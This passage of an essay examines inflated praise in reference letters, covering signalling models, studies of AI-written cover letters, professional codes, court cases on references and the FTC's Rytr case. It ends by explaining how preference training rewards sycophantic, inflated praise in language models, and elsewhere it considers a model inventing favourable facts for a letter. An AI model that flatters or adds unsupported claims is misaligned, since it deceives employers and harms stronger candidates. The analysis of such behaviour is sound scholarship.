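| Relabelled | "phenomenal" | "outstanding" | "good" | 1.5 bits | 0% |

Sobel proves a general version of this for conversations in which the choice of words has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. If senders replace every message with a different one and receivers adjust, everyone can make the same decisions as before. The argument from convention is strongest here, because "outstanding" has come to mean "middling", much as "terrific" no longer means "terrifying".

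Real references look more like the crowded convention, at least where forms have a highest box and referees tick it for 40% of candidates. A reader who knows this convention correctly thinks that an "outstanding" candidate has a one in three chance of being strong. But even if she discounts every letter perfectly, she can't tell which "outstanding" candidates are the strong ones, so she might still appoint the wrong person.

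A crowded letter is not necessarily dishonest. An employer who confirms only the dates someone worked there is uninformative but honest. But that employer openly declines to assess the employee, whereas Lee's letter looks like an assessment.

### When readers can't discount correctly

Câmara, Jia and Raffiee (2022), in *Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations*, study a reader, in this case a hiring firm, who knows referees are biased but not how biased each one is. In their model, a referee privately learns whether a candidate is good or bad and decides whether to recommend the candidate. The referee benefits if the firm hires the candidate, but his reputation suffers if the candidate turns out to be bad. He recommends every good candidate, and recommends a bad one only if he wants that candidate hired enough to risk his reputation. The firm uses his reputation to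 work out how often someone like him lies, then compares his candidate with one it has found elsewhere.

For example, suppose half of all candidates are good, and a referee recommends all of these and half of the bad ones. The firm should think that a candidate he recommends has about a 67% chance of being good. If a more careful referee recommends all the good candidates but only one in ten of the bad ones, the chance is about 91%.

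These discounts are right on average, but the lies still mislead readers. When the first referee recommends a bad candidate, the firm thinks the candidate is probably good. If he had said nothing, it would have known that the candidate was bad. The argument from convention is mistaken because a reader can be right about letters in general and still be wrong about the one she is reading.

Câmara and colleagues assume that a referee with a better reputation has more to lose from a lie. In their model, trusted referees therefore lie less and become more trusted, while referees with poor reputations can get stuck in a "reputation trap". Referees also lie less to firms that can attract excellent candidates elsewhere, because a false recommendation does less to get someone hired there. Employers with weaker alternatives therefore get less reliable references, though they may need them more. These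 results require the firm to know the referee's reputation. The hiring manager who reads Dana's letter has never heard of Lee, so she doesn't know whether to treat it like the careful referee's or the careless one's, and Lee has little reputation with her to lose.

Even within a small profession, people exaggerate by very different amounts. Norcross remembered a recommendation letter in which a prominent philosopher called a student's dissertation the "best dissertation I've ever read, with the possible exception of the Tractatus", Wittgenstein's famous early book. The department interviewed the candidate and was disappointed. Norcross stopped trusting the man's letters after reading many more like it over the next few years, but a reader who saw only one couldn't have learned this. The letters also opened by deploring inflated praise and promising the plain truth. Someone who writes that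 is asking readers not to discount his praise, so he can't also rely on them to discount it.

Readers can make the opposite mistake with letters from abroad. Norcross found British letters much less inflated than American ones, and more than once had to remind himself that a lukewarm-sounding British letter might be very strong. A reader new to the field might not know this, and would then underrate a candidate because her referee was British.

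Discounting every letter by the same amount can also be unfair to whole groups of candidates. In *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, Hirtle and Kovner analysed 6,400 letters for more than 2,200 new economists. Letters were shorter and less positive for candidates in macroeconomics and finance, and notably less positive for Asian candidates. Letters for women and for Black or Hispanic candidates were weaker in some respects. If these gaps reflect referees' habits more than candidates' abilities, a uniform discount will further penalise candidates whom referees have already underrated.

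Finally, readers have no convention for discounting factual claims. Knowing that "outstanding" usually means "good" doesn't help a reader work out what is true when a letter says "she mentored two junior colleagues". She could only treat all such statements as possibly invented, which would hurt candidates whose referees had told the truth. So even if readers discounted every adjective correctly, Lee would have no excuse for including the mentoring or for writing that Dana has never missed a deadline.

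Lee can test the argument by asking what the letter is supposed to achieve. If Lee would be content for the hiring manager to read "outstanding" as "good", Lee is following a convention. But hoping that she will take the word at face value means hoping to deceive her, and the convention doesn't excuse that. Lee may also have a third motive, which is to keep her from underestimating Dana.

### How a measured letter can harm Dana

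The claim that Lee must exaggerate to be fair to Dana deserves to be taken more seriously than the claim that nobody minds. Suppose four people apply for two jobs: one strong, two middling (including Dana), and one weak. The employer prefers candidates described as "outstanding" and chooses at random between people with equal praise. The table shows each person's chance of getting a job.

| How the referees write | Strong | Dana | Other middling candidate | Weak |
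|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honestly | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All in the crowded convention | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| All in the crowded convention except Lee, who calls Dana "good" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If Lee alone is candid, Dana loses a fair chance at a job to someone no better than she is. Dana bears the consequences of Lee's choice to be honest, and she may never find out why she lost that chance.

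Lee's choice of "good" harms the employer as well as Dana. Other referees use "good" for weak candidates, so the employer now believes that Dana is weak. The word is literally true, but it deceives the employer by Sobel's definition, because "outstanding" would have given her a more accurate belief about Dana. This seems to me a decisive objection to any rule that requires referees to use words in their dictionary sense and ignore how readers will take them.

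But it doesn't follow that Lee should write "outstanding". Lee can instead write that Dana ranks fourth among twelve analysts and describe what she did on the migration. That tells the employer more than either adjective, and the employer can understand it without knowing the convention. Several contributors to the Leiter Reports discussion said they ignored superlatives and looked for an explanation of why the candidate's work was good.

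Unfortunately, this doesn't always protect Dana. Some readers only have time to skim for adjectives, and some forms replace the letter with boxes to tick. Contessa had seen colleagues search letters for "even the tiniest shadow of a clue" that the writer had doubts, and thought this made defensive exaggeration natural. A reader like that would seize on "fourth of twelve". Honest referees can reduce the risk to their candidates, but I don't think they can remove it.

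Exaggeration also harms the strong candidate, whose chance falls from 100% to 67% when every referee uses the crowded convention. Dana's chance rises to 67%, which is higher than it would have been if everyone had been honest. Lee is right that Dana shouldn't suffer for other people's exaggeration, but Lee can't know how much exaggeration would be just enough to make up for it. Lee hasn't seen the rivals' letters, and they may be restrained.

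A contributor to the blog discussion called the arms race between referees a "collective rationality paradox". It is a collective action problem, in which each referee acts sensibly but the result is bad for the group. It isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, because not everyone would be better off if all referees stopped exaggerating. Strong candidates and employers want the convention to change, but middling candidates do better when referees exaggerate than when they are honest.

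### What happened when cover letters became cheap

Language models could make this problem worse by making impressive letters easy for everyone to write. The best evidence so far comes from applicants' own letters. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers send a written proposal with a price. They looked at 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250.

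The researchers had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job details and avoided boilerplate. They gave extra weight to signs of tailoring, but a proposal that the worker had mostly copied from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring. They also used click data to estimate how long each worker had spent reading the job post and writing the proposal.

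Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers who spent more time on their proposals wrote better-tailored ones and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers responded to this, so a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a $25.67 price cut. For jobs posted after March 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut.

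Proposals that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. But among workers who used the tool, those who spent more time on their proposals had lower scores, and across all proposals after ChatGPT, a good score no longer predicted a successful job. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about a worker from the differences.

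Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring with a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT, simulating what would happen if written proposals lost all their value as a signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Real proposals, however, kept more than half of their value to employers. The drop in their value was observed rather than simulated, but other things changed too, including the number of applications per job, which more than doubled.

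In two field experiments, Abbas Nejad and colleagues (*Labor market signals*, 2026) also found that cover letters became less informative. Language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most. This didn't get applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared less about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models put more value on good letters written by people.

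We should be careful about applying these results to references. A freelancer's proposal was useful mainly as evidence of effort, which a language model can imitate instantly. A reference is useful mainly for what the referee has seen of someone's work, and that still has to come from the referee. If Lee's letter says that Dana cut reporting time from three days to one, that sentence is just as informative when a model wrote it. The freelancing studies also measure how well applicants tailored their writing, not how much they exaggerated.

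Part of a reference's value does come from the effort behind it, though, and this part could disappear in the same way. In *Love and Letters of Recommendation*, O'Hara (2026), a philosophy professor, writes that he used to worry that application forms pushed him to exaggerate his students' abilities. He now worries that words have become so easy to produce that nobody will read his honest letters.

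### One writer for many referees

If Lee stops exaggerating, only Dana's prospects change, but a language model that writes a large share of all references can change what the words mean.

Suppose a language model wrote one letter in ten and used "outstanding", "good" and "adequate" honestly, while human referees kept to the crowded convention. If readers couldn't tell the letters apart, a candidate described as "good" would have only an 18% chance of being middling, and would otherwise be weak. So the model's honesty would still harm most of the middling candidates it described. If the model wrote half of all letters, that chance would rise to 67%. The harm to each honestly described candidate therefore shrinks as the model's share of letters grows, as long as readers notice the change.

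The fairness argument is also weaker for an AI model. Lee can say that Dana's rivals have inflated letters that Lee had nothing to do with, but a widely used model may have written several of those letters. If it exaggerates for Dana because her rivals' letters are exaggerated, and does the same for each of them, it adds to the inflation that is supposed to justify its exaggeration.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick proposed that if benevolent deception is ever permissible, we should weigh the gain from each deception against the damage to people's confidence in each other. When one referee exaggerates, the candidate may gain a lot while confidence in references suffers very little. When the same model exaggerates for all the applicants, the damage to confidence adds up, but the gains largely cancel out because an advantage for one applicant is a disadvantage for the others.

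A model that exaggerates whenever someone asks could also push references beyond the crowded convention. Many referees probably hold back now because they find inventing praise uncomfortable or tedious. In Kartik's terms, this is part of the cost of lying, and a model that writes the letter removes some of it. If referees ended up calling weak candidates "outstanding" too, the word would carry no information. Readers would also find it harder to learn, as Norcross did, which referees are generous if the same model had written all their letters. But a model that tied its words to the evidence could make British and American letters easier to compare.

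The nearest human equivalent may be the placement director, who helps a university department's students find jobs and often reads all their references before employers do. The Leiter Reports discussion began with a complaint that some placement directors were asking referees to remove rankings that placed a candidate below others. The placement director at Rutgers replied that he corrected careless phrases that might do unintended damage, but had never asked anyone to remove a remark that was damaging because it was true. A placement director's choice between improving letters this way and inflating them can affect dozens of letters.

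Commercial pressure may encourage AI companies to allow exaggeration. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) analyses a theoretical market in which companies sell writing help to people who want to demonstrate their ability. When a company makes its tool more useful to weaker applicants, stronger applicants may have to buy more help to stand out, so the company can profit from making imitation easier. In this market, competition between companies with the same technology keeps ability visible, while a monopoly can conceal it. The applicants write about themselves, and the companies choose prices and features rather than how honest the text is. But a similar worry applies to references, since a referee who wants superlatives can switch to a more obliging AI model.

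A developer that made its model more restrained would also have to think about the first people the model described after the change. Medical schools that changed their reference forms could tell readers what the new categories meant. If a developer changed its model without telling anyone, hiring managers would still read "good" as "weak", and the first candidates to get honest letters would be in Dana's position.

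## What professional codes and the law allow

Publicists, ghostwriters and lawyers wrote favourably about other people long before language models did, and their professions have rules about how partisan they may be. Courts have also ruled on a referee's duties to the person described and to anyone the letter puts at risk. The rules differ a good deal between roles, so it matters which role a model most resembles when it drafts Dana's letter.

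### Publicists

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA), a voluntary association, lists advocacy first among its members' values. According to PRSA's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, members are "responsible advocates for those we represent", so a publicist may present a client's best side. But members must be honest and accurate in everything they communicate, check the truth of what they release for a client, and correct their errors promptly. They should turn down clients who would require them to break the code.

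PRSA counts some omissions as lies. In one of its examples, a corporate publicist gives a misleading impression of the company's performance by knowingly failing to release financial information. In another, a member declares a client's product safe without disclosing evidence that it isn't. By this standard, a short press biography of Dana could leave out her written warning, because readers don't expect a biography to include disciplinary history. A press release that praised her careful documentation and left out the warning would probably break the code.

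Publicists must also tell the public whom they speak for. PRSA's *Disclosure* (2018), an ethics advisory, gives the examples of a chief executive who poses as a stock analyst to praise her own company and an agency that posts favourable comments about a client under an invented identity. The praise could be accurate in both cases, but readers would take it for an outsider's opinion and fail to discount it. The advisory also condemns "phantom experience", such as a portfolio that implies someone led a project when they had only a minor role. If Dana had only helped with the migration, Lee couldn't fairly call it "her migration project" and let the hiring manager think she had led it.

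British publicists have similar rules. The PRCA, a trade association, forbids reckless falsehoods as well as deliberate ones, which would cover a publicist who adds a plausible detail without checking it.

These codes are weakly enforced. PRSA no longer emphasises enforcement, although its board can still expel a member whom a court has convicted or a government agency has sanctioned. The code is therefore better evidence of what publicists think they should do than of what they do.

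The professional bodies hold the human responsible when AI is used. Michael Cherenson, a panellist at a PRSA webinar, said "AI is not a moral agent" (PRSA, *Member Mondays Recap*, 2026). In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Public Relations published an AI guide in June 2026, which its president said would help practitioners to "stay accountable for the work they put their name to" (CIPR, 2026). The institute's code of conduct already asked members to check that information is accurate before releasing it.

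Andrea Gils Monzón, who helped to update PRSA's AI guide, says in PRNEWS's *PRSA Updates AI Ethics Guidelines for 2025* that the guide advises publicists to disclose AI's part in a text when it is significant, especially if knowing about it could change how people take the message. They may not need to when AI has only supported their thinking and a person has meaningfully shaped the result. Using AI to draft a press release is ethical if the release is accurate and a human has reviewed it. Under this test, a doctor recommending a student would probably not have to disclose anything if she dictated her own observations and edited the model's draft, but probably would if she uploaded the student's CV and signed whatever came back.

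### Ghostwriters

Publicists often write in a client's name, and it isn't clear that their own rules permit this. PRSA's *Ethics and Social Media* (2015) links fairness to the full disclosure of "authors and sponsors", and treats posting under a false identity as a violation. Taken literally, this might rule out a blog post that an assistant writes in an executive's name. Practitioners disagree about whether ghost blogging is ethical. Platform Magazine reports two proposals for making it acceptable. The first is for the writer to get the content from the named author and have them approve the final text. The second is for the blog to carry a note saying that the executive doesn't write every post but endorses them all.

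PRSA's position on plagiarism doesn't settle the matter either, because it defines plagiarism as an *unauthorised* use of someone else's words, and a ghostwriter authorises the use. *More Codes of Ethics* quotes the ghostwriter Ali Lincoln on passing her words to someone else: "I've consented to this and am compensated for it." Her consent means the client hasn't stolen her work, but a reader who is misled about whose judgment the text contains never consented to anything.

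Medical journals take the strictest view. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, expects each author to contribute substantially to the work, draft or critically revise the article, approve the final version, and accept responsibility for it. Someone who only helped with the writing belongs in the acknowledgements. The committee also says chatbots can't be authors, because they can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work.

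The editors had good reason to be strict. In *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010), Adriane Fugh-Berman used documents from lawsuits to describe how the drug company Wyeth paid a firm called DesignWrite to produce articles that favoured its hormone treatments. Academics then published them under their own names. A doctor reading one of these articles would have thought an independent expert had weighed the evidence, when the drug's seller had helped shape the argument.

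Speechwriting doesn't deceive anyone in this way. People who listen to a president want to know what the president is committed to, and they can learn that no matter who wrote the speech. They already assume that presidents favour their own policies, so the speechwriter, unlike the drug company, adds no hidden bias.

A reference letter falls between the two. The hiring manager relies on Lee's independent knowledge of Dana, much as a doctor relies on a researcher's knowledge of a drug, but she has less reason to care who wrote the sentences. If Lee supplies the facts and opinions and a model writes them up, the model does roughly what a legitimate medical writer does, except that nobody has acknowledged its help. If Dana writes the prompt, chooses the facts and sends Lee the result to sign, the letter is more like one of the Wyeth articles, because Dana, who has the most to gain, has shaped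 a judgment that seems to be Lee's.

### Lawyers

Lawyers are allowed to be more one-sided than any of these writers. The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, allow a trial lawyer to present only the evidence that helps her client. Under Rule 3.3, however, she must not knowingly make a false statement to the court, leave one of her own important false statements uncorrected, or offer evidence she knows is false. She must also tell the judge about any binding legal authority that directly counts against her client if the other side has not mentioned it. She usually doesn't have to volunteer damaging facts, because the opposing lawyer can look for and present them.

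Rule 4.1 bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to people outside the court. She generally has no duty to inform an opponent of relevant facts, but the rule's official comments recognise that a partly true statement can be a misrepresentation if it misleads. Under those comments, if she were selling the used car from the paltering experiments, she would probably break the rule by answering a question about past problems with praise for how the car started in the cold.

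The comments also use the argument from convention. When a lawyer says in a negotiation that her client won't accept less than $50,000, she ordinarily isn't making a statement of material fact, because negotiators don't take such remarks that way. This convention covers bargaining positions but not facts about the thing for sale, and the argument about references has the same limit.

Lawyers lose much of this freedom when nobody is present to argue the other side. If a lawyer asks a judge for an emergency order before the opponent has heard about the case, Rule 3.3 requires her to tell the judge all the material facts she knows, including the ones that hurt her client, so that the judge can make an informed decision. The hiring manager who reads Dana's letter is in a similar position, because nobody will send her a second letter with the case against Dana.

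The bar association's Rule 3.7 also generally prevents a lawyer from acting as advocate at a trial where she is likely to be a necessary witness. A witness speaks from personal knowledge, while an advocate comments on evidence others have given, and a jury might not be able to tell which a lawyer was doing if she did both. People who write references do both all the time. Lee uses the letter both to report what Lee saw and to argue for hiring Dana, and the hiring manager has to work out which sentences are testimony.

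### School counsellors

A school counsellor who recommends a pupil to a college has a similar mixture of duties. The American School Counselor Association's ethical standards make the student her primary obligation and protect what students tell her in confidence, so she can't report everything she knows, even if a college would find it useful. But the college also depends on her, since it has no other way to learn how the pupil behaved at school.

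An older statement of good practice from the National Association for College Admission Counseling, which represents both high schools and colleges, offered a sensible partial solution. It asked schools to adopt a written policy on whether they tell colleges about disciplinary offences. If a school never reports suspensions and colleges know this, a letter that mentions none doesn't falsely suggest a clean record. Lee's company could do the same by stating in every reference that it doesn't disclose written warnings. The hiring manager could then ask Dana about them.

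### References that are too harsh

The law of references has developed mostly through cases about seriously flawed letters, and the leading English case concerns an unfair attack. In July 1989 the insurer Guardian Assurance bought the firm where a Mr Spring sold insurance policies. The new chief executive, who didn't get on with him, dismissed him less than three weeks later without explanation. Spring then applied to represent another insurer, Scottish Amicable, which had to take up references under the industry's rules. The House of Lords' *Spring (A.P.) v Guardian Assurance Plc and Others* (1994) includes the text of Guardian's reference, which reported a former superior's view that Spring was "a man of little or no integrity and could not be regarded as honest" and described a serious case of mis-selling. Scottish Amicable rejected him, as did two other companies that received the same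 reference.

The trial judge found that Spring had been incompetent in the mis-selling case but not dishonest. Debra Lee-Moore, the compliance officer who compiled the reference, had accurately recorded what her colleagues told her, and the judge found her neither malicious nor negligent. Two of those colleagues sincerely believed their allegations but had made them without a thorough investigation.

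The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whether an employer owes the subject of a reference a duty to take reasonable care, and the majority ruled for Spring. He could not easily rely on defamation law, which protects a referee who makes a false statement without malice. LawTeacher's *Spring v Guardian Assurance plc* (2018) explains that Lord Woolf thought this left people in Spring's position with too little protection. According to LawProf's *Spring v Guardian Assurance [1994] 3 All ER 129*, Lord Goff based the duty on the special knowledge an employer gains from its experience of an employee.

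Lord Keith dissented on grounds of public policy. The main worry was that referees who feared lawsuits would stop writing frankly, or stop writing references at all. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Cox v Sun Alliance Life Ltd* (2001) quotes Lord Lowry's answer. He weighed the near certainty of harm to someone whose career a careless reference has ruined against the mere possibility that some referees would be deterred, which he called a "spectre conjured up by the defendants". His answer is strong on the injustice to Spring, but he may have dismissed the deterrent too quickly. Many employers now confirm only job titles and dates, although they may have other reasons.

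Lee-Moore was in much the same position as a model that drafts from someone else's notes. She reported her sources correctly, but the reference was still unjust, and the judge blamed the people who had supplied careless allegations. Similarly, if Lee tells a model that Dana is unreliable and the model reports this as Lee's view, Lee has the main duty to check it. But this defence covers only what the sources said. Lee-Moore would have been in a much worse position if she had made up the mis-selling case just because references for dismissed salesmen often contain one.

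Employers sometimes negotiate the contents of a reference, as in the *Cox* case. Michael Cox, a branch manager, left Sun Alliance in 1990 after a dispute with his staff. The company agreed in a settlement to tell future employers that he had resigned and to send them an agreed summary of his career. The summary left out the dispute, and the court called it "favourable if somewhat bland". A personnel manager then made damaging remarks about Cox to his new employer by telephone, and he had to leave that job too. The trial judge called the allegation of financial impropriety "baseless", and the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence. Lord Justice Rix acknowledged the old employer's difficulty in "doing justice both to the former employee and to the truth".

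In *Bartholomew v Hackney* (1999), the English Court of Appeal held that a reference must be true, accurate and fair and must not mislead as a whole, but need not be comprehensive. This is close to a fair selection, except that the employer owes the duty to the employee. The duty therefore protects Dana from a letter that mentions only her warning and her nine late projects, without giving the hiring manager a right to hear about them.

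Employment law can discourage candour. Law Gazette's *Employment law* describes an employer that told a worker's prospective employer about complaints she had never heard of and had no chance to answer. The tribunal found that this was misleading and could have destroyed her career, and that the employer had fundamentally breached her contract. Dana knows about her written warning, so Lee could mention it more safely than a colleague's private, uninvestigated complaint.

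### References that are too kind

The leading American case about excessive praise concerns Robert Gadams, who worked for several Californian school districts in turn. Officials at three of them sent a college placement office recommendations for him, on forms which stated that employers would see them. According to the complaint, the officials knew of accusations of sexual misconduct with pupils, and two of the districts had pressed or forced him to resign because of them. One official nevertheless praised his "genuine concern" for students and wrote, "I wouldn't hesitate to recommend Mr. Gadams for any position!" Another recommended him "without reservation". After a fourth district hired him as a vice principal, a 13-year-old pupil, Randi W., alleged that he had molested her in his office.

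In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the California Supreme Court decided whether a student could sue the school districts that had recommended the vice principal she accused of molesting her. No trial had taken place, so the court assumed her allegations were true and asked whether they would make the districts liable.

The districts argued that their letters contained no false statement because they neither mentioned nor denied any complaints. The court disagreed and called the letters "misleading half-truths". Once the officials chose to describe Gadams's character and his relations with students, they had to include the facts that materially qualified that description. By recommending him for any position without reservation, they strongly implied that he was safe with female pupils.

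The districts also argued from convention that no reasonable person assumes a letter of recommendation contains the whole truth, so a letter that lists only good qualities misleads nobody about the bad ones. The court rejected this argument for these letters because praising Gadams's "outstanding rapport" with everyone implied something about his conduct with children, though a letter that covered only his budgeting skills might not have.

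The court also considered the fear that referees would stop writing references. It pointed out that the officials could safely have written either a letter that disclosed all the relevant facts or a "no comment" letter that confirmed his dates of employment and made no claims about his qualities. The law penalised them only for offering praise that the accusations contradicted, not for failing to volunteer the accusations to another employer.

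The court limited this duty, however, to misrepresentations that create a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury to someone else. Without a physical injury or a special relationship, it thought that free communication between employers should take priority. Dana's incomplete documentation is unlikely to injure anyone, so another applicant who loses the job could not use this ruling to sue Lee. The hiring company might still have an ordinary fraud claim if it could prove that Lee deliberately deceived it and that it lost money as a result, but few employers would sue over hiring an analyst.

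The two leading cases give referees an incentive to be too kind. The subject of a harsh letter can sue and has every reason to, but an overly kind letter rarely leads to a lawsuit unless it hides a danger of physical harm. Neither court gave any rights to the better candidate who loses a job because of someone else's inflated reference. The law therefore tolerates many letters that would fail the earlier tests for omission and false implicature. Judges accept this to keep employers talking to each other, not because they think such letters are honest.

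### Puffery and fake reviews

Advertisers have more freedom to exaggerate. Under the doctrine of puffery, a seller is not liable for vague boasts that no reasonable buyer would take as statements of fact. In *Pizza Hut v Papa John's* (2000), a US appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but thought it became a misleading statement of fact in advertisements that compared the company's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't proved that the claim affected what people bought.

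The same words can be puffery in an advertisement and a serious claim in a reference. A summer camp could advertise "staff who relate well to children" and few parents would treat this as proof. In Gadams's letters, a nearly identical phrase counted as a factual representation, because the writer had worked with him and the reader would rely on what the writer had seen. Lee therefore can't defend "outstanding" just by arguing that it would be puffery in an advertisement.

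A testimonial combines the two genres, because it is an advertisement that relies on a witness's credibility. Since October 2024, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has forbidden businesses to write or sell reviews or testimonials by people who don't exist or never used the product, or that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. The rule covers AI-generated reviews, and a business also breaks it by buying such reviews, or publishing such testimonials, when it should have known they were fake. If Dana became a freelance analyst, she could ask a model to polish a real client's comments for her website, but not to invent a client.

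The FTC rule applies to commerce, so it doesn't normally cover a reference from a former manager to a new employer. But its distinction between enthusiasm and invention is still useful. Buyers can allow for a customer's enthusiasm, and the FTC doesn't try to judge whether "fantastic service" was only good, but it treats an invented experience as deceptive, however modest the praise.

### The Rytr case

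In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a small company with an AI writing service, of breaking consumer-protection law by offering a feature that generated testimonials and reviews. This is the closest a US regulator has come to deciding whether the maker of a writing tool is responsible for flattering text its users request. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. When the FTC announced the case, it also said that the tool's reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

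The ban lasted about a year. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported on 22 December that the FTC had set it aside. By then the agency had a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original decision, and the White House had told it to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. Politics aside, the legal reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* is worth taking seriously.

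Under US law, a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive the public. The FTC recognised at least three situations where this applies:

- The company supplies the deceptive marketing material itself.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive people.

The commissioners found none of these in the Rytr complaint. The agency had not alleged that any false review had been published, and it had conceded that the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a real customer to edit. Some users had generated huge numbers of reviews, but the agency had not alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that they were using the reviews illegally. Ferguson had argued that the original theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, paper and typewriters.

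He is right that a tool shouldn't be illegal just because someone could misuse it. Banning every AI-drafted testimonial would also stop an honest customer who writes badly from getting help. But the comparison with pencils is weak in one respect, because a pencil doesn't add facts. If a user types "good plumber" and the tool adds that he arrived within the hour and fixed a leaking boiler, the false details came from the tool. An honest user might miss them, as Lee might miss the invented mentoring.

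The third situation on the FTC's list is the most relevant to a language model in conversation. Rytr had a general idea of what its customers might be doing, but a model that has read Dana's file and is told to "say she has never had a warning" has specific evidence about one letter. Its developer wouldn't necessarily be liable, because the company's employees may never see the conversation and the FTC's order concerns advertising, not references. No court has settled the question for advertising or references. Still, "knows or has reason to know" works well as a moral test, and it closely resembles the conditions under which a ghostwriter is complicit.

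### Advocates and witnesses

| Role | How partisan the writer may be | What the rules forbid | What readers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicist | May present the client's best side | Falsehoods and omissions that mislead the public | Who is behind the message |
| Speechwriter | As partisan as the speaker | No special rules | Nothing; audiences expect speechwriters |
| Medical writer | Must leave the judgment to the named authors | Hidden authorship | That a writer helped |
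| Trial lawyer | May present only one side's evidence | Knowing falsehoods and false evidence | Whom she represents |
| School counsellor | May support the pupil | Breaches of confidence, false records | Ideally, whether the school reports offences |
| Referee | May concentrate on strengths | Careless criticism; praise that hides a risk of physical harm | Nothing, though an honest referee makes the limits clear |
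| Advertiser | May boast vaguely | False factual claims and fake reviews | Who paid for an endorsement |

The usual explanation for these differences is that an advocate may be one-sided because everyone knows she is an advocate, while people trust a witness to report what she saw. This explains most of the cases in the table. A speech, for example, can be partisan because the audience knows whose it is. The Wyeth articles were wrong because they disguised an advocate's case as a witness's findings, and the agency's favourable comments under an invented identity were wrong for the same reason.

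But readers' knowledge can't be the whole explanation. A judge who hears an emergency request knows whom the lawyer represents, yet the lawyer still has to disclose the unfavourable facts. Investors know that a publicist works for the company, yet PRSA still calls it lying by omission when the publicist gives a misleading picture by withholding results. In both cases the audience knows that the account is partisan but can't get the missing information from anyone else. One-sided advocacy is easiest to defend when the audience both knows that it is one-sided and can get the other side from someone else.

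No one needs to answer a one-sided eulogy, because the mourners have nothing to decide. An award nomination is a harder case, because the judges have to choose and rival nominators usually promote their own candidates without looking for faults in others. Nominators can leave out ordinary weaknesses, since judges expect that, but they should hesitate to leave out something like a finding of plagiarism against a nominee for a research prize.

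Referees are partly advocates, because applicants choose them and readers know this, so Lee doesn't have to list every late project. But the hiring manager could get an argument for hiring Dana from Dana herself. The manager asks Lee because Lee has watched Dana work, and using that position to hide something important would take advantage of the trust that made the letter worth requesting.

### Which role a model has

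A model that drafts Dana's letter may be most like a lawyer who drafts a statement for a witness to sign. The model isn't a witness itself, because it has never seen her work, and it isn't an advocate in the lawyer's sense, because readers don't know that it is involved or whose side it is on. In England and Wales, the Bar Standards Board lets barristers draft witness statements, but they may include only evidence that they reasonably believe the witness would give if speaking in person. They can put the evidence in order, cut what is irrelevant and improve the grammar, but they can't add a helpful fact that the witness never mentioned.

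This rule transfers well to references. The model could turn Lee's notes into good prose and concentrate on Dana's strengths, but it would have to leave out the mentoring unless Lee said it happened. The rule also implies that the model's role changes with the text. In a toast or an award nomination, it can be as partisan as the speaker or nominator, but in a staff appraisal it is helping someone who is supposed to assess the employee.

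The penalties that back these professional standards don't carry over to a model. A lawyer can lose their licence for lying to a court, and an employer that writes a careless reference may have to pay damages, but a model has no licence or money to lose. This matters for enforcement, but it doesn't show that the standards are unsuitable for a model. PRSA's code describes good conduct even though it has almost no penalties behind it. A developer can also train a model to follow a rule directly, without the threat of penalties.

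The limits on a lawyer's partisanship apply to AI models better than the reasons for it do. A defence lawyer may hold back damaging facts partly because the state is trying to punish her client, who has a right to a defence, and because a prosecutor will argue the other side. Dana has a strong claim to a fair reference, but nobody has a right to a glowing one. So even if a model could truthfully call itself Lee's representative, it wouldn't have a lawyer's permission to withhold damaging facts from the hiring manager.

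A human professional also usually knows more about the client. PRSA expects its members to investigate whether what they release is true, and a lawyer can interview witnesses and demand documents. A model often has only one short message from a stranger, such as Lee, who says he manages Dana. The model therefore has more of an excuse if Lee deceives it, but less basis for adding claims of its own.

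## How preference training rewards inflated praise

A model drafting Dana's letter has little basis for adding its own claims, but its training may still make it likely to add them. During preference training, people compare drafts, and the model learns to write more like the ones they choose. Even if they choose the flattering draft only slightly more often than the accurate one, the model can end up flattering most of the time.

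### From comparisons to a reward

For a request like Lee's, a rater might choose between a draft that calls someone "one of my stronger analysts" and one that calls her "the best analyst I have managed". Raters don't need to see Lee's own request, because the reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons and applies what it has learnt to new drafts.

The reward model gives each draft a number, its reward, so that the gaps between rewards predict the raters' choices. Developers widely use the Bradley–Terry formula for this, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training.)

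chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

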